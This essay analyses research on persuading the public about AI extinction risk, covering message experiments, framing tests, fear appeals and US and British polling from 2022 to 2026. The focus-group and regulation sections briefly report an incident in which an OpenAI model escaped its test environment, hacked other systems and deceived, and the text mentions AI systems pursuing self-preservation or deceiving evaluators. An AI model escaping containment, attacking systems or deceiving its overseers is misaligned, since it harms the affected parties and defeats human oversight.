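Research on other political subjects gives a sense of how large a change in belief is normal. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political opinions on a 100-point scale before and after a chatbot argued for one side. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 points (41 per cent) more than a static message did, which implies about 7 points for the static message and 10 for the conversation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a single message tailored to the believer lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group, and a full conversation lowered it by about 12.5.

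By that standard, the Observatory's 6.8 points is an ordinary result for a one-sided message, and AI Impacts' 1.3 points is a poor one. What a 7-point change means also depends on the starting estimate. A person who goes from 13 to 20 per cent has raised her estimate by about half but still thinks that AI will probably not cause extinction.

Outside the laboratory, persuasion is often much weaker. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and estimated that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes had an effect when measured immediately, but the effect faded. Party loyalty probably explains much of this. Few voters have a comparable loyalty to one view of AI, so warnings about it should have more effect.

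Some of any effect will fade. A month after the conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. If the Observatory's 6.8 points faded at the rate in that British study, between 2 and 3 points would be left after a month. Wilson, AI Impacts and the Observatory measured the effect in the same sitting in which people saw the message, so their results cover only the first few minutes. To estimate how long the effect lasts, the Observatory relied on earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. News coverage could slow the decline by repeating the warning, or speed it up by drawing attention to other concerns.

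Everyone in a survey sees the message, but most people scrolling on their own phones never come across it, and those who do can leave after one second. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, had 635 Chinese adults look at a mock social-media post about an AI risk for 40 seconds before they could continue. ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), while a single video that the group paid an established creator to make drew 1.6 million and an episode of the science channel SciShow that the group sponsored drew 1.8 million.

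The paid video reached about 200 times as many viewers as the group's whole channel. No experiment has found one text about AI risk to be 200 times as persuasive as another, so campaigners probably gain more from choosing the right outlet than from improving the wording.

Even 1.8 million views would barely change the national average. If each view came from a different American adult who watched to the end and raised their estimate by 7 points, the average across all of the country's roughly 260 million adults would rise by about 0.05 points, of which perhaps 0.02 would remain after a month. Changing national opinion this way would take hundreds of such videos, or an event that puts the subject on every news programme for weeks.

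An average can also hide a few people who change their minds completely, and they may matter more to a movement that needs a critical mass of committed members. A second set of surveys, which the Existential Risk Observatory ran in April 2023, shows some sign of this. A CNN item raised the mean estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 9 points but the median by much less, so a few participants changed their estimates a lot while the typical one changed little. It is uncertain whether such people go on to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that, in research in other fields, changes in attitude do not always correspond to changes in behaviour.

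### Who changes their mind

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spent 13 minutes at Harvard presenting the case that AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches in the physics department, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common objections, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Respondents estimated the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming companies continue largely unimpeded.

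About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both surveys in a way that allowed the two researchers to match their answers. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, though 61 per cent of them did not change their answer. How far people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Average change in points |
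|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern makes sense because someone who has heard an argument before has already reacted to it. It suggests one public talk to newcomers may change beliefs more than ten talks to the same enthusiasts. The fall among experts comes from only two people, too few to interpret.

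The Harvard audience was far from typical. Its members had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they arrived with a median estimate of around 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, half of those present are missing from the results, and the speaker helped write them up. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure to agree with the speaker. They also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, which might have changed how much listeners thought they had known beforehand.

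Kestin and Soares note that the people whose estimates shifted also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that beliefs really had changed. But spending an hour on any subject can make people feel surer of their opinions about it, so I would not put much weight on the confidence ratings.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. One of these ideas is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final goals are. On a scale from 1 to 5, academics rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 3.27, people in industry at 3.57 and safety researchers at 1.57.

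Field suggests that communicators should therefore start by teaching these concepts. That might work, but people already worried about AI are more likely to take up safety research and learn its vocabulary, which would produce the same pattern even if learning the concepts persuaded nobody. Only about a tenth of the experts he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

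Many people who reject a warning about AI have understood it. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* collected reasons from Americans who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement, in a survey where 59 per cent agreed and 26 per cent disagreed. In 23.4 per cent of the reasons, respondents denied that AI would cause extinction. Some people thought that AI was not yet a threat or that other dangers were more imminent, and 8.8 per cent expected humans to keep it under control. These objections call for different answers, since someone who thinks nuclear war is more urgent might accept every technical claim about AI and still disagree with the statement.

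### Messengers and opponents

The Existential Risk Observatory suggested that news outlets are more persuasive when people trust them. In its April 2023 surveys of 50 people each, 52 per cent of those who read an item from *The Economist* became more aware of AI as a cause of extinction, compared with about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. Average concern rose by 1.5 points out of 10 for *The Economist* and by 0.7 to 0.9 for Fox. More than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, compared with an average of less than 60 per cent for Fox.

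With samples of 50, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the items differed in content as well as source. Other results don't fit the explanation well. The Fox video raised estimates of extinction by about 8 points, roughly as much as *The Economist* did. Two articles in *Time* carried the same trusted name but raised estimates by 11 and 4 points. To isolate the messenger's effect, researchers would have to put different names on the same text. A survey experiment on AI's environmental impact came close to this design, and whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference.

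The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners often rely on, did worst of the ten real arguments that AI Impacts tested. A commenter on the results offered a plausible explanation. Participants read that experts give extinction a substantial chance, "e.g. 5%", but their own median estimate was already 11 per cent and their average was 24 per cent. A typical participant who deferred to the experts would therefore have lowered their estimate. The two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that expert agreement can also make people more favourable to AI. Campaigners who cite experts should first check whether the experts' estimate is higher than their audience's.

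The heads of AI companies have mixed success as messengers about AI risk. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious ran focus groups whose members recorded their reactions to a script. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), Musk's warnings made an impression on many respondents, although a majority did not trust him to manage the risk.

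For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model from OpenAI escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Participants had treated catastrophic risk as conjecture in July, but now found it plausible. The story may not fully explain the change, because the firm had no control group and had also rewritten other parts of the script, for instance to admit that the subject sounds like science fiction. Still, the change is consistent with the idea that an event gives people who don't know whom to trust something they can judge for themselves.

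Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who heard only one side. In its first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate of the chance of catastrophe and 7 raised it. If participants who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in 80 polls. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall.

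The Harvard audience also heard objections and its estimates still rose, but a committed advocate was there to answer them. Engagious tested an optimistic script against its warnings and found that participants didn't believe many of the promises about health, food and the economy. So opponents don't always win, but a campaign that looks persuasive in a one-sided test may achieve little once they reply. One reader of the AI Impacts results proposed a fairer test, in which a response follows each counterargument.

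## Which warnings make people want to act

Someone can raise her estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 13 to 20 per cent and still do nothing. Campaigners who want her to sign, call or march must choose a frame, the aspect of the issue their message puts first, and they disagree about which one works. Some want to tell people outright that AI could kill everyone. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay addressed even to people in AI policy, advises speakers to treat the danger as obvious and serious. It argues that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat the belief as shameful.

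Others want to start with harms that people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that hurt children. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults a technical community for warning about extinction before it had built a broad coalition. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction.

### Eighteen messages, best and worst

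Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online using 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

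They used best-worst scaling, which market researchers call MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the strongest and the weakest as a spur to action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Suppose the four are A, B, C and D, and she picks B as strongest and D as weakest. Her two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, since B beats A, C and D, and both A and C beat D. Only the order of A and C remains unknown. Over 15 questions she sees each message about three times, and the whole sample sees each one about 3,500 times. The simplest score for a message is

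(times picked as strongest − times picked as weakest) ÷ times shown,

which runs from −1 to +1. Analysts often fit a statistical model instead, but it uses the same comparisons.

The method prevents respondents from rating everything highly, as they tend to do on ordinary scales. But they must pick a best and a worst message in every question, so the scores average about zero however people feel about the messages. If messages about jobs, inequality and extinction persuaded 30, 29 and 28 per cent of listeners to sign a petition in one country, and 3, 2 and 1 per cent in another, a best-worst test could rank them identically in both. A campaigner therefore can't learn from the test whether the top message would make anyone act, or whether the bottom one would put anyone off.

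In the October test, warnings about jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues write that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but in their breakdown it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A theme's score also depends on the three messages used to test it. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was about zero. Three different messages about extinction might have scored higher or lower. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also concern mass death, scored higher than those about inequality or mental health, so the test doesn't show that people ignore warnings about every kind of catastrophe.

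The result for jobs has a different weakness, which is that people who pick the jobs message as the strongest may still never call their representatives. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the remedy. They often saw retraining as their own responsibility.

People also predict their own reactions poorly. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026, *Tell don’t ask*) ran a randomised field trial with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People told the researchers that gentle and polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better on Facebook, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

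The people who ran the October test all work for organisations engaged in advocacy, policy or communications, and they present it as validation of a case they had already made from psychology and polls. They take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious wish to see messages about extinction do badly. Even so, the test relied on people's predictions of their own actions, so its results need support from a trial that observes what people do.

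### A trial with a real petition

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial of 11 arguments about AI with 3,467 participants. Arguments about the environment increased willingness to act the most, those about jobs ranked much lower, and those about extinction came last, according to the lab's own account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, an essay by a technology founder, gives the scores as 100 for the environment, 58 for jobs, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction.

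The environment's top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab measured the other harms relative to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14 per cent of people were willing to act, or that extinction moved a seventh as many people as the environment did. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end, which is better evidence of action than any rating. But that figure covers the whole sample, so it doesn't show how many signed because of an argument about extinction.

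*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding proposal for message experiments, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent donors. That fund has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so it has a stake in the finding that environmental arguments work best. The lab preregistered the trial, which limits its freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards, but a replication by researchers without climate funding would still be useful.

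Both tests ranked extinction last, in two countries and with different methods. Their results differ on jobs, though Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test an environmental theme, which might have ranked above jobs. The founder's essay describes the same pattern outside surveys. About 300 people came to the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town drew more than 1,800 signatures. But joining a march takes far more time than signing a petition, and a comparison of signatures alone favours the 2025 superintelligence statement, which drew over 134,000 from around the world.

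### Starting with jobs and ending with catastrophe

Campaigners can also use both frames in the same message. The script that Engagious tested in August 2026 began with current problems, including jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, and then covered the Hugging Face incident. It then turned to future catastrophes, first those caused by people misusing AI and then those caused by AI itself, and ended with things the government could do. Conservative and liberal men and women took part in both rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August.

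By the second round, Engagious had concluded that this sequence worked with both sexes and both ideologies. The firm doesn't say how many people took part or who the client was, and focus groups are usually small. It also doesn't report testing the same script with catastrophe first, so the order may not have mattered. The firm had expected present concerns to make talk of catastrophe more credible, but in July, before it added the incident, those concerns were not enough to persuade conservatives.

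Another result from July may matter more to campaigners. Participants supported six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- government tests of AI systems for risks, run by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
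- more say for citizens over data centres

Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general, which they associated with bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

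### Why extinction might leave people passive

Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological causes but concede that they have no direct evidence that any of them applies to AI.

The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of their own mortality make people anxious, and they protect themselves by holding on to their existing worldview and dismissing the message. But the paper's best example of a story that did reach the public is the death by suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had been confiding in a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the news broke in August 2025, and searches for "AI regulation" rose too.

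The paper also has to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, was influential. It points out that viewers knew the pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. But if thoughts of death put people off, those memories should have made the film less effective. The theory is also in some doubt, because 21 laboratories jointly repeated one of its classic experiments in a project called Many Labs 4 and did not find the effect.

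The second proposed cause is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every six months will be 1,024 times as large after five years. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every six months will predict that it will be only 11 times as large. Even educated people who know about this error make it, so it may well lead them to think that dangerous AI is further away than it is. However, large job losses also depend on AI improving quickly, and people respond to warnings about jobs. Underestimating growth therefore can't explain the ranking unless people think that AI is already taking jobs, in which case the warnings differ because job losses are more visible.

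A lack of personal reference, the third cause, fits the results better. Everyone has been a teenager, and many have lost a job or feared it, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This idea draws on the self-reference effect, which is mainly a finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Remembering it doesn't guarantee that they will act on it. Research on climate change is more relevant, and it shows that making the danger feel nearer in time or place only sometimes increases people's willingness to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) found that exercises that had people think about the future were the most effective at motivating a broad range of actions, including donating and volunteering. This suggests that a distant harm can motivate people if they take the time to imagine it.

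A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume any bias, is that most people think extinction from AI is unlikely and job losses are likely, and they respond more to the likelier harm. This would be a mistake only if they gave too little weight to how much worse extinction would be, and there is some sign that they do. In the Zurich experiments described below, participants rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about as high as the impact of present harms. Either the rating scale was too limited to show the difference, or few participants really imagined the end of humanity when they answered.

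### Fear and something to do about it

The model of fear appeals that communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 may help explain which warnings make people want to act. A person who hears a frightening message first judges how serious the threat is and whether it could affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores it. If it frightens her, she considers whether the recommended action would work and whether she is able to take it. She tries to reduce the danger if she thinks both are true. Otherwise she tries to reduce her fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker exaggerates. For example, a smoker who hears a radio warning about lung cancer may book an appointment if it also mentions a clinic that helps people quit, but may switch off the radio if it doesn't.

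On this model, warnings of extinction are the most likely to frighten people without helping them. Extinction is about as severe as a threat can be, but the suggested remedy is often a call to one senator or an international treaty that no government has yet proposed. By contrast, a resident who opposes a data centre can go to the council meeting where members will vote on it.

Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the model in a 2015 meta-analysis of 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. The effect was about 0.4 when the message also assured people that they could do something effective, and about 0.2 when it did not. Witte was therefore right that a remedy helps, though frightening messages had some effect without one. The researchers found no circumstances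 in which fear appeals backfired. Most of these studies concerned health, where the person who acts gets the benefit. Someone who calls her senator about AI makes all the effort herself but gets a tiny share of the benefit, so the same reassurance may have less effect.

Sinclair et al. found that climate messages stressing how much certain actions help the environment reliably persuaded people that the actions help, but did not consistently get people to take them. For AI, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* compared fearful and hopeful appeals. Both increased support for regulation. Hopeful appeals had the larger effect, partly because they convinced people that regulation would work, while fearful appeals had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The best emotional tone may therefore depend on what a campaigner is asking for.

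Climate studies don't settle the question of tone either. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports on a test of 17 approaches with 31,324 Americans, and its headline credits positive messages. On Facebook, urgent messages and pictures of floods did better than polite messages. But an urgent message can also tell people exactly what to do, as Extinction Rebellion's did, and under Witte's model those instructions should help.

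In the Social Change Lab's trial, anger was the emotion most closely associated with action. Anger usually has a target, such as a company or an official, so angry people have an idea of where to complain. This is only a correlation, though, and people already inclined to act may be quicker to get angry.

### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that talk of a speculative future catastrophe distracts people from harms that AI does now, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits the companies responsible. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested whether such warnings distract people in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans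 and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only their content would differ between groups. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the critics were right, these headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's.

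| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
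| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests about three would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upward. Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly more than noise. The one decrease, in Study 2, has a p-value just above 0.05 and did not recur in the larger Study 3. If extinction headlines distract readers, the effect is too small or too inconsistent for these experiments to establish.

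The experiments don't rule out every form of distraction. A participant who rates each harm separately can become more worried about all of them, but a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with one grant has to choose. The experiments also tested the distraction hypothesis in only one direction, so they don't show whether a campaigner who leads with jobs will make her audience care less about extinction.

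### What support won through jobs and children can buy

If the public acts on the harms it can see, it may get laws that address only those harms. Suppose a campaign about children wins age limits for chatbots and a campaign about jobs wins a retraining fund. A developer could comply with both laws and still train the same frontier system as before. Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes a similar limit on earlier victories, such as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition, which were local and dealt with specific harms rather than larger systemic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that their strategy could stall at age restrictions or content warnings, and that such measures could even calm the public before anyone has built the capacity to regulate.

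They reply that present harms can also lead to general safeguards. A scandal about chatbots and suicide could produce compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also apply to catastrophic risks. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda. The founder's essay gives the example of Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of concern about children on social media. The government later extended it to AI chatbots. The founder calls the overlap with what frontier AI needs "the least proven claim here".

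How much carries over depends on the measure. Whistleblower protection carries over well if the law covers any serious danger, because an engineer can then report a loss of control as safely as a threat to children. Testing carries over less well, because a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm reveals little about whether a system would deceive its evaluators. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't cover systems that a company is still testing, as OpenAI was when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Liability carries over worst, since nobody could sue after human extinction, although the threat of lawsuits over smaller accidents may still make developers more careful.

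The Engagious result suggests that campaigners needn't wait for this spillover. If people support government tests and a kill switch without fearing catastrophe, a campaign can open with risks to children and still ask for measures meant to prevent a catastrophe. But those measures may be dropped when a bill is negotiated. Developers are likely to resist the most expensive provisions hardest, and a parent who called her senator about chatbots may not notice if the tests of frontier systems are cut from the final text.

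## How public opinion on AI changed from 2022 to 2026, and why

Survey experiments measure how a message affects the people who see it. To track opinion across the whole public, researchers need polls that repeat the same question in the same words. Comparing one firm's figure from 2023 with another firm's from 2026 mostly measures the difference between the two questionnaires, and that difference can be very large.

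In US polls that repeated the same questions, awareness of extinction risk from AI started very low and more than tripled between 2022 and 2026. General concern about AI jumped in 2023, and since then it has shifted from Republicans to Democrats more than it has grown. AI's salience has barely changed, and hardly anyone calls it the country's biggest problem.

### Awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans four times, in an open-ended question, to list three events that could cause human extinction. Otto reports for the Observatory that 7 per cent named AI in December 2022, 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024 and 24 per cent in 2026. If each survey had about 300 participants, the margin of error on the difference between two of them is around 6 points. The rise from 7 to 24 per cent is therefore much too large to be chance, and the rise from 15 to 24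 probably is too, but the rise from 12 to 15 could be noise.

Otto doesn't consider the 24 per cent very meaningful by itself, because some participants answered carelessly or contradicted themselves. The trend is more trustworthy, since careless answers probably affected all four surveys about equally. But the trend may be biased too, because the participants came from Prolific. People who regularly take online studies have probably seen more and more of them about AI, so they may have learned of the risk sooner than other Americans.

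### Concern

Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has the best long-running series on general concern. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

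| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

Concern about AI in the US rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed within two points of that level since. Since 2023, it has risen by 10 points among Democrats and fallen by 10 among Republicans, so the two changes cancel out. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

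Pew's question covers everything from homework to job applications, so it is a poor measure of concern about catastrophe. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. If liberals are about a quarter of American adults and nobody else changed their mind, the 19-point rise among them adds only about 5 points to the national figure, so national totals alone would hide most of the change.

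Answers to other repeated questions have changed modestly or not at all. In December 2025, 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The increase was 13 points among liberals and among voters under 30. Reuters/Ipsos found 62 per cent concerned in October 2026, about the same as in August 2025. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed since March.

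Worry has also been growing in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov published it after a week of public warnings in September 2026, but the rise may have started long before that week.

A claim in circulation says that Seismic Foundation surveys in five countries found concern about losing control of AI falling from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, but Seismic's own paper reports concern holding at around 60 per cent. Both can't be true of the same question put to the same population. A 31-point fall would also be much larger than any change that Pew or YouGov recorded, and would have come while American concern was flat or rising. I suspect somebody compared two different questions, or counted the answers differently, such as "very or somewhat worried" in one year and only "very worried" in another. The supposed fall should carry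 no weight unless someone can show that both figures came from identically worded questions and answers.

### Why polls from the same month disagree

In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A Politico poll from the same month found that 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Six months earlier, 52 per cent of voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans (Fox News, *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*). The Observatory's open question produced a figure of 24 per cent.

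| Survey | Danger in the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI threatens human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University | AI threatens human survival | Very concerned | 38% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | AI destroys humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate risk | 63% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | AI destroys humanity | Almost certain or significant risk | 37% |
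| Fox News | AI takes control of humans | Extremely or very concerned | 52% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, in Otto | None, since people list dangers themselves | Names AI | 24% |

Much of the difference between the Quinnipiac and Politico results comes from the middle of the scale. The shares of people giving the stronger answers are within a point of each other. Someone who gives extinction a 2 per cent chance could reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it but would probably not call it a moderate risk. The Observatory's open question gives a much lower figure, partly because nothing in it prompts people to think of AI.

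Changing a few words in a survey question can affect the results as much as changing the response scale. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. On the same scale, 48.6 per cent put AI in the top two categories of risk for society, 34.7 per cent did so for the average American and 24.1 per cent for themselves. A campaigner could accurately cite this survey as showing that about half of Americans think AI very risky, while an opponent could use the answers about personal risk to say that about three quarters don't.

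The high figures also include people who aren't worried about AI escaping control. When Quinnipiac University asked people to choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents. Someone who fears that a terrorist will use AI to make a virus would count towards the 73 per cent. That person would probably support controls on who can use the most capable systems, but might see no reason to stop companies from building them.

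The wording of a question can even determine which party looks more worried. In the Fox poll, which ended on 2 March 2026, fear of AI taking control was highest among very conservative voters, at 63 per cent, and was 58 per cent among Republicans. But in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, from a survey in almost the same weeks, 47 per cent of Democrats expected AI to hurt the overall economy, compared with 27 per cent of Republicans. Eom and colleagues had found almost no gap between the parties on AI's risk to society the previous autumn.

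The gap YouGov found between liberals and conservatives in September may therefore be partly due to phrasing. "Take control" may worry conservatives who distrust distant authorities, in a way that "the end of humanity" doesn't. Or conservatives may have become less worried over the summer, once Donald Trump was publicly dismissing the danger. Fox could settle this by asking its March question again. The Politico poll also showed a gap by September, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters seeing at least a moderate risk, against 60 per cent of Trump voters.

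### Salience

Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question about the most important problem facing the country. The nearest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". According to Gallup (2026), fewer than 0.5 per cent of respondents gave an answer in this category in every month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1 per cent did. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* reports 1 per cent in both polls after July. One extra person could account for the change, because in a poll of 1,200 people, five mentions round down to zero and six round up to 1 per cent. Gallup had also recorded 1 per cent in December 2025.

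Only slightly more voters pick AI as a top issue when a poll lists it as an option. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent of voters chose it from 16 options as the country's biggest issue, and another 3 per cent put it second. On the same question in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2 per cent put it first and another 2 per cent put it second. The total was 4 per cent both times, compared with 46 per cent for the cost of living in June and 45 per cent in July.

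Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) reports a far higher figure, with 44 per cent of registered voters calling AI very important to their vote in the congressional elections. But voters could say this about as many issues as they liked. The shares for all 16 issues add up to 823 per cent, so the average voter called about eight of them very important. AI came eleventh, ahead of environment and climate policy but far behind the economy at 84 per cent. Many of the voters who called AI very important will, like the nurse in Ohio, vote on other issues.

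The best evidence that AI has become more salient would be a rise from 7 to 21 per cent in the share of respondents who pick it as a top issue, a finding attributed to Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), Navigator's own report from December 2025, doesn't confirm the rise. Its text gives neither figure, and one of its charts is titled "Few Prioritize AI as a Top Issue Right Now". Even if both figures are right, they are comparable only if respondents answered the same question and could pick the same number of issues, because someone who may pick five issues is much more likely to include AI than someone who may pick two.

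Repeated poll questions don't show that AI's salience rose more than belief in its dangers in 2026. A larger rise in salience was plausible, because many people already thought AI dangerous and that year gave them reasons to think about it more often. But Gallup's and Echelon's measures of salience changed by no more than sampling error, and Quinnipiac's and Reuters/Ipsos's measures of concern were also flat. Pew's 44 per cent might be a large increase on 2025, but there is no earlier wave to compare it with. The Echelon figures also stop in July, so they don't cover September.

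Part of the explanation may be that other problems grew faster, so any new worry about AI had to compete with rising prices to be a voter's top concern. The share of Americans who were very concerned about gas and energy prices rose from 43 per cent in January 2026 to 74 per cent by early October, after a military conflict with Iran, according to Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Half were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy.

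The same competition exists elsewhere. In the 107 countries and areas that Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) covers, people's leading concerns were the economy, work, governance and safety.

### What could have caused the changes

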